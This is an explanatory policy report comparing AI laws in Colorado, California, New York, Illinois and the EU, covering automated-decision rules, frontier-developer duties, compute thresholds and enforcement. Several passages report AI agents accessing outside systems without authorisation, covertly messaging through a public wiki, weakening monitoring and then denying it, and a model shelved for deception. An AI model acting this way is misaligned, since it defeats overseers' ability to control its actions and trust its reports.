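The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That is roughly 830 hours in total to cover every employer, landlord, lender and school in the state that uses such software. The attorney general's existing consumer-protection staff can help, but the budget is far too small for routine inspections.

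### The patient whom the act leaves out

Colorado's act covers decisions on insurance claims, but it would probably not help the customer whose back operation the insurer refused. The act exempts organisations covered by the federal medical-privacy law HIPAA from its main duties, except in employment. The exemption includes health insurers and their contractors, such as the maker of the claims agent. An insurer could therefore owe an explanation to a rejected clerk but not, under this act, to a patient. An insurer also counts as complying if a separate state law on insurers' use of algorithms applies to it.

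The patient has other protections. Federal law requires health insurers to explain a refusal and to allow an appeal, which can end with an independent reviewer. Colorado's insurance commissioner can also write new rules on what insurers must tell customers. Legislators had a reasonable case for leaving insurance to the regulator that already supervises it. But the appeal process does not generally require an insurer to reveal that an AI agent took part, so patients and journalists may never connect many similar refusals to one faulty product.

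### The fight over Colorado's draft rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, describes a first draft from August that fills some gaps in the statute. Under the draft, an employer could not explain a rejection by referring to "internal standards or policies". The person reviewing the rejection would need protection from managers' pressure and could not use automated decision software to review it. The draft also uses the term "midstream developer" for a company that builds another company's decision tool into its own product. The midstream developer would have to obtain the other company's documents and pass them on, a duty the statute does not spell out.

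As in New York, the hardest part is deciding when software influences a person's decision. Suppose a recruiter sees that the tool gave an applicant 42 out of 100, reads the application, and rejects it. The draft offered two tests of whether the score mattered. Byte Back thought companies could escape the law more easily under the second, which the attorney general chose in a revised draft in October. However, the revised draft presumes that the score mattered if the recruiter looked at it and reached a result consistent with it. The employer can rebut this by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

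In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the presumption penalises accuracy because it applies to a careful recruiter who happens to agree with a good tool. That is true, but the employer holds the evidence of how the recruiter worked. Without the presumption, an investigator would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and many employers could declare themselves exempt, as they could in New York.

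Crenshaw also objects to a requirement to name each source of an applicant's data, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had said only that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from banking and other industries asked for more time at the public hearing on 26 October. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked there for stronger rules. Companies then had a little over two months before the act's start date.

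The lawsuit could delay enforcement again. According to the National Law Review, the April order requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the 2024 act or any law that replaces it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that the state cannot punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides on that request. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that the new act dropped many of the provisions xAI attacked, which may leave the court with little to decide. xAI could still argue that compulsory disclosures restrict speech.

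### The European Union's bans and high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act is stricter than Colorado's law because it bans some uses and requires testing for others. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for photographs to build facial-recognition databases. The ninth, added in 2026, covers systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

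These bans are hard to enforce. An employer that illegally measures its staff's emotions is unlikely to disclose it, and many member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

High-risk uses are legal but come with duties. They include sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring people for credit. The provider, who makes the system, must manage risks throughout its life, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design it so that a person can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also show that it meets the Act's requirements. The deployer, who uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, watch for problems and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

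A deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

For example, an insurer might buy a general chatbot to draft letters and later use it to rank job applicants. The insurer would then have to document and assess the system as if it had built it. The chatbot's maker would normally have to give the insurer information to help with this, unless it had clearly forbidden high-risk uses. This rule stops companies from avoiding the Act by repurposing an ordinary product, but it also puts a maker's duties on a firm that may know almost nothing about how the model was trained. The firm may get some of that information through separate EU duties on the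 developers of general-purpose models.

The EU list has a gap like Colorado's. It includes the use of AI to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, but not private insurers' decisions on claims. An AI agent that refused to cover back operations in Europe might face none of the high-risk duties, although European data-protection law would still apply.

The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to start in August 2026. In June the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release announced final approval of a postponement, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. These duties will now start in December 2027, and those for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as surgical robots, will move from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would use to prove compliance were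 not ready. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the high-risk duties demand too much and that the EU has only delayed the problem, because the amendment left them largely intact.

The delay is evidence that the Act is hard to prepare for. The same requirements have to suit exam marking, credit scoring and surgical robots, and engineers have to turn each requirement into something a company can measure. No one yet knows whether the duties prevent harm, and people applying for jobs or loans will wait about another year for them to take effect.

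### Regulators with power to stop a product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI under existing medical device law. Its public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Most reached the market after the manufacturer showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no new trial on patients.

Some AI medical devices turned out to have faults after the FDA had authorised them. Researchers writing in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 examined 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. So many early recalls suggest that better testing could have caught some faults before any patient was involved. Recalls are also partly a sign that the system works, because someone noticed the fault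 and the manufacturer had to act.

Medical regulation was strict for the products it covered, but Epic's sepsis tool was not among them and reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. At the time, companies could argue that software that only advised doctors was not a medical device. In 2022 the agency said it considered software that predicts urgent conditions such as sepsis to be a device, and in April 2024 it authorised an AI sepsis test from another company.

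The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future updates to a product after sale and how it will test them. The manufacturer then needs no new application for updates within the plan. An insurance regulator could require a similar plan before an integrator replaces the model in a claims agent.

California's regulators can act faster because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. The state suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the crash.

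The state used a narrower restriction on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, Fortune reported. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

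Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a strong reason not to take the cars off the road altogether. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and about rare situations, such as a closed road with workers on it, because they barely affect an average.

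The freeway order may still reduce safety, since some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. The regulator accepted that risk to remove a specific danger, and did not restrict the well-tested service. A rule on the model could hardly have distinguished between roads in this way. However, Waymo develops its driving system and runs the cars, so the state could give a single order to one company that controlled both.

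Older laws on discrimination and data protection have also produced results. iTutorGroup used software that automatically rejected female applicants over 55 and male applicants over 60. One applicant discovered this by reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the process. The drivers relied on European data-protection rules that had applied since 2018.

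These cases support Perault's argument that existing law already covers AI, but they depended on an applicant's lucky experiment and on drivers who had a union's help. A government can also stop enforcing existing law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended differences between groups, the kind a biased ranking tool is most likely to produce.

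### What compliance costs, and who estimated it

A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated the cost of the duties on high-risk AI for a typical system worth €170,000. The provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, together about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A deployer might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

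The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes new technology regulation, used figures from the same study to reach much larger totals. It put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years, and the cost to a small business with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. Most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality-management system, which many makers of regulated products already have. The researchers who did the study replied that the think tank had included costs that companies would bear anyway and had counted far too many systems as high-risk.

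Both estimates date from before anyone had complied, and the final Act differs from the draft they were based on. But they suggest that the first regulated product is expensive and later ones are cheaper, which favours large companies. In Colorado, Crenshaw complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate. The criticism is fair, although the Chamber gives no figure in its objection either. An estimate should also count what people lose when software wrongly refuses them a job or a home, which is harder to price than lawyers' hours.

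### Washington against the states

Much of the uncertainty in America comes from the federal government's attempts to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration published a framework for federal legislation, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes. In July 2026 a federal proposal against state laws still singled out the Colorado act, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

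An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to cancel state AI laws since the order.

Companies have a reasonable complaint about differences between states. California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's act both take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California covers software only if it substantially replaces human judgement and the business passes a size or data threshold. Colorado also covers software that only assists human judgement, in organisations of any size, including charities. A tool whose rankings a recruiter reads and weighs could therefore be exempt in San Francisco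 but regulated in Denver. California also requires businesses, with some exceptions, to offer either an opt-out from the software or an appeal to a human.

A single federal standard would resolve the differences between state laws if Congress wrote one, but suspending those laws without a replacement would remove protections in the meantime. The House draft of June 2026 would suspend only state laws on AI development, but the administration has also opposed laws on use. The first law it targeted in court covered decisions on jobs, loans and housing, so a state law that regulates use may still be pre-empted. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differing state laws to remain in place after the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

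Minnesota's narrow ban on software that fakes intimate images has so far survived a court challenge. It took effect on schedule in August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had sued a few days earlier on free-speech grounds. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to block the law mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI could still win, because the refusal rested more on timing than on whether the ban is constitutional.

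### Enforcement in other countries

Many governments have put AI under existing regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance and strategies relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Of the 101 instruments, 25 applied to a particular sector. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. The duties fell mostly on deployers, buyers, platforms and firms that were already supervised.

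Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions concerned what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and Schwab and colleagues warn that bans on use can be enforced only after harm occurs. Some rules on use apply before any harm, however, such as the requirement that a driverless car have a permit before its first trip. The survey is also poor evidence that governments prefer to regulate use, because a country without a frontier developer cannot license one and so regulates the companies it can reach.

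The laws that have most clearly changed companies' behaviour let a regulator withhold or withdraw permission and required companies to report to it. New York's law did neither. It relied on tens of thousands of employers to decide whether they were covered and then publish evidence against themselves. Colorado's act has better definitions and a useful right to an explanation, but it also depends on companies recognising that it applies to them, and on one office with little money.

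Permits would be hard to extend to every use of AI. California deals with a few driverless-car companies, and the FDA deals with manufacturers that expect inspection, but almost any employer can subscribe to a ranking tool in an afternoon. For insurers, banks and hospitals, the simplest course is to authorize their existing supervisors to demand logs and error rates. Ordinary employers and landlords have no such supervisor, so a duty on the few hundred firms that sell them decision tools would probably be easier to enforce.

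## How laws on frontier developers have worked

California has regulated frontier developers since January 2026, and the European Union could enforce its duties on general-purpose models from August of that year. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that take effect in January 2027. These four sets of rules cover far fewer companies than a rule on hiring software. They mostly require developers to write down how they manage risks, publish part of what they write, and report serious incidents to the government.

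### Four laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU has documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models of almost any size, and heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The table covers only the heavier EU duties.

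| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or smaller models that the Commission designates |
| Revenue test for the main duties | $500m | $500m | $500m | None |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published from January 2028 | Sent to the AI Office; a summary published if needed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
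| Use inside the company | Regular risk summaries to the state | Regular risk summaries to the state | Regular risk summaries to the state | Disputed before release |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |

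All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger. The EU's deadlines come from its Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers can meet the Act's duties. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The state laws cover only "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. The EU's rules also cover dangers such as large-scale manipulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models,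 risks and kinds of harm than any state.

The main document the state laws require is a safety framework, which must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it then does, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risk from its own use of the model. Each company decides what its framework says, but breaking that framework is against the law. A cautious developer can therefore end up with stricter legal duties than a careless one, and every developer has a reason to keep its promises vague.

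Within weeks, there was a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that the framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI, which had written the framework, replied that it interpreted the rule as requiring the safeguards only if such a model could also act independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

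The penalties are unlikely to settle such arguments. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum fine for that company would be $600 million. Publicity and employees' right to report violations, which California and Illinois protect, probably matter more to a large developer than the states' fines.

### How to count training computation

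An outsider can estimate a model's training computation from two numbers. Let *N* be the number of parameters the model uses on each token (a word or part of a word), and *D* the number of tokens it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters afterwards. The total is therefore roughly

*C = 6 × N × D*.

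The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the American one.

SB 53 also counts the computation used in later training, such as training that rewards good answers. If Meta had used another 7 × 10^25 operations for later training, the total would have reached 1.08 × 10^26, and the model would have crossed the American threshold after its initial training. The statute does not mention failed runs or the computation used to make artificial training data, two of the gaps that Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do count the computation used to make artificial data.

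According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 said its fixed threshold would go out of date. SB 53 addresses this by having a state department recommend new definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The revenue test leaves another gap, since a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train a model above the threshold without being required to have a safety framework.

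### When a customer becomes a developer

Integrators often retrain a model for their own purposes, which can make them its developer under EU law. The European Commission's guidelines say that a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for models with systemic risk.

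If the maker of the claims agent retrains Llama 3.1 on a billion tokens of old insurance files, the same formula gives about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/16,000 of the number used to train the original model. The threshold for becoming a developer is 1.3 × 10^25 operations, about 5,000 times as many as the firm used, so it remains an integrator.

The computation threshold spares small firms, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Someone can train an open model to stop refusing harmful requests using a tiny fraction of the computation that went into the original, and would stay far below the threshold. The American laws are even less likely to cover such a person, because they define a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself used.

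### What a company has to report

In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would have nothing to report on the day it discovered the theft. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU's Code of Practice gives a company five days to report a serious security breach of a model on the market, including the theft of its weights. The difference is large because a warning is most useful before anyone has used the stolen model.

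Most of the agent incidents of 2026 would probably fall outside California's definition too. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems and Australia's Medicare portal. One category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied it comes close to meeting this description, but the company would first have to judge that the risk had risen.

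Nobody outside the state government can tell how many incident reports California has received, because SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. The state will publish anonymous totals starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Secrecy can keep others from exploiting weaknesses described in the reports, but it also means that the first American frontier AI law has produced almost no public evidence about incidents in its first year.

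The states cover internal deployment better than the EU does. A large developer in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it names. This would cover the successor model that a developer uses internally in March and sells in September.

### The AI Office's first four months

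The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, held technical talks with developers for a year before it could punish anyone. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI companies in Europe, had found the earlier supervision very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models.

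More than 30 companies received the August requests, which dealt with security, safety and copyright. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mainly to firms not already in talks with the office. OpenAI's agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, which OpenAI publicly confirmed on 5 September. The Commission said two days later that the company had filed an incident report, but it would not disclose the date. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, recall a model.

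By mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a recent Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

Lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies have a good argument that it does not, because it excludes models that have not reached the market. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess dangers that arise from development as well as from sale and use. If the companies are right, the EU has strong powers over models on sale but weak powers over incidents like those that prompted its questions.

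No fine, restriction or recall had become public by early December, but four months is too short to expect one. Developers do have some reason to answer the EU AI Office's requests accurately and fully, because a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. The office may still be too small for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that New York will charge large developers to fund the office that supervises them. Illinois will also charge large developers.

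### What companies did without being made to

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before the law required them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first in 2023, and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already had them. The law made the frameworks compulsory, gave the public a right to see them, and made developers liable to penalties for not following them. It probably changed the behaviour of the leading companies less than that of developers that would have preferred to publish nothing.

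In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

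None of the four laws sets a testing standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. SB 53 may have put some pressure on OpenAI, because releasing a model in breach of the company's own framework would have been illegal, but a $1 million fine is small compared with the value of a flagship release. The decision was OpenAI's, and it shows that testing before release can stop a product. But the outcome depends heavily on the company, since a competitor with the same test results and lower standards could have put the model on sale in all three states.

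In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, provided a rare outside review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

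A safety argument based on models' limited ability stops holding as they improve, so METR's agreement is less reassuring than it first sounds. Without the withheld examples, a reader of the public version would have formed too favourable a view. This is also relevant to the state laws, which let companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

METR's review, which no law required, examined whether the company's conclusion about risk was justified. The Illinois audits may not replace it. From 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with its duties, and will assess its internal controls. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework exactly. But the auditor will see unredacted documents, and the developer cannot decline the audit, as the company could have declined METR's review.

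The strongest compulsory step in the United States was taken under a different kind of law, export controls. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government used them to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. An executive order the same month set up voluntary government testing of models before release. Five developers have testing agreements with the government's AI standards centre.

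### Proposals in Washington

Some of the companies now say they want the law to require more. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

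Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because one company's delay barely slows the others, which is an argument for a rule that binds all developers.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The plan could favor Anthropic, which can afford resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor. A revenue threshold like the states' could exempt small entrants. The waiting period, however, would set back the leading company most, and Anthropic had the top-ranked public model when Amodei wrote. The government could also use a power to block training against companies it dislikes. Clear legal criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

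*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, enough to matter to a large developer.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework a mixed review. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it is a single statute that overrides state law. Londoño considers a patchwork of state laws costly, confusing and self-defeating.

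The complaint has less force against the frontier laws than against the laws on automated decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard built on one template. A developer must still deal with three agencies and two reporting deadlines. But all three laws let a company meet some of their requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. Illinois also requires that the federal standard include audits. Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication without cancelling the state laws. The House draft of June 2026 proposes a suspension instead, and these three laws are its obvious targets.

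Opinion on how much to require only partly follows party lines. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants assurance that laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. After the November elections, Londoño (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a presidential veto on heavy rules leaves room for light ones.

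### Why some duties started on time

In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule in August 2026, while those on high-risk uses were delayed to 2027 and 2028. The American record is more mixed, so it is not clear that frontier rules are generally easier to bring into force.

| Law | Whom it binds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model duties | Developers | Enforceable on schedule |
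| EU high-risk duties | Makers and users of products | Postponed |
| California's SB 1047 | Mainly developers | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Started on schedule in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | Narrowed before its start in January 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier act | Developers | Main duties set for 2028 |
| Illinois's law on AI in hiring | Employers | Started on schedule in January 2026 |
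| Colorado's 2024 act | Makers and users of products | Postponed, then replaced |

Illinois reverses the European order by regulating adoption first. Its hiring law, which bans discriminatory use of AI and requires employers to tell workers when they use it, took effect two years before the state will require a safety framework from frontier developers. New York's frontier law went through a milder version of what happened in Colorado. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature rewrote it.

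One explanation for the European pattern is that the EU has few model developers to deal with. Officials could spend a year in talks with them, and independent experts could write a single Code of Practice for them in about ten months, while the technical standards for high-risk uses were still unfinished. If this explanation is right, frontier rules have an advantage, though a rule that starts sooner does not necessarily prevent more harm. The number of companies cannot fully explain the American outcome, because SB 1047 would have covered only a few and still failed.

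How much a law required of companies explains the American cases better. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, a year apart, for the same handful of companies. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to damages for a catastrophe and required them to be able to shut a model down. Only SB 53, which has neither provision, became law. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those close to existing company practice became law. The explanation also fits rules on use, since the Illinois hiring law required little and Colorado's first act required much more. It is weaker for the EU, where fines on model developers can reach 3% of turnover.

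Opposition also varied. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California State Assembly, while two industry groups opposed it and three more opposed it unless it was amended. The Illinois frontier act passed 110 to 0 in one chamber and 52 to 5 in the other, MeriTalk reports. But Colorado's replacement act passed almost as easily, so lopsided votes may show only that legislators had already removed what companies disliked. If frontier laws survive because the regulated companies agree to them, the fact that they took effect on time shows what those companies will accept, which may be less than the public needs.

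Illinois's yearly audits, scheduled to begin in January 2028, would help to separate these explanations because they put a heavier duty on the same few companies. Neither California nor New York requires anything as demanding, and legislators in both states considered outside audits and dropped them. If the Illinois audits begin on time, the small number of companies is probably the main reason frontier laws have gone smoothly. If Illinois postpones or weakens them, Amodei's much more demanding plan is likely to run into the same trouble as the laws on use.
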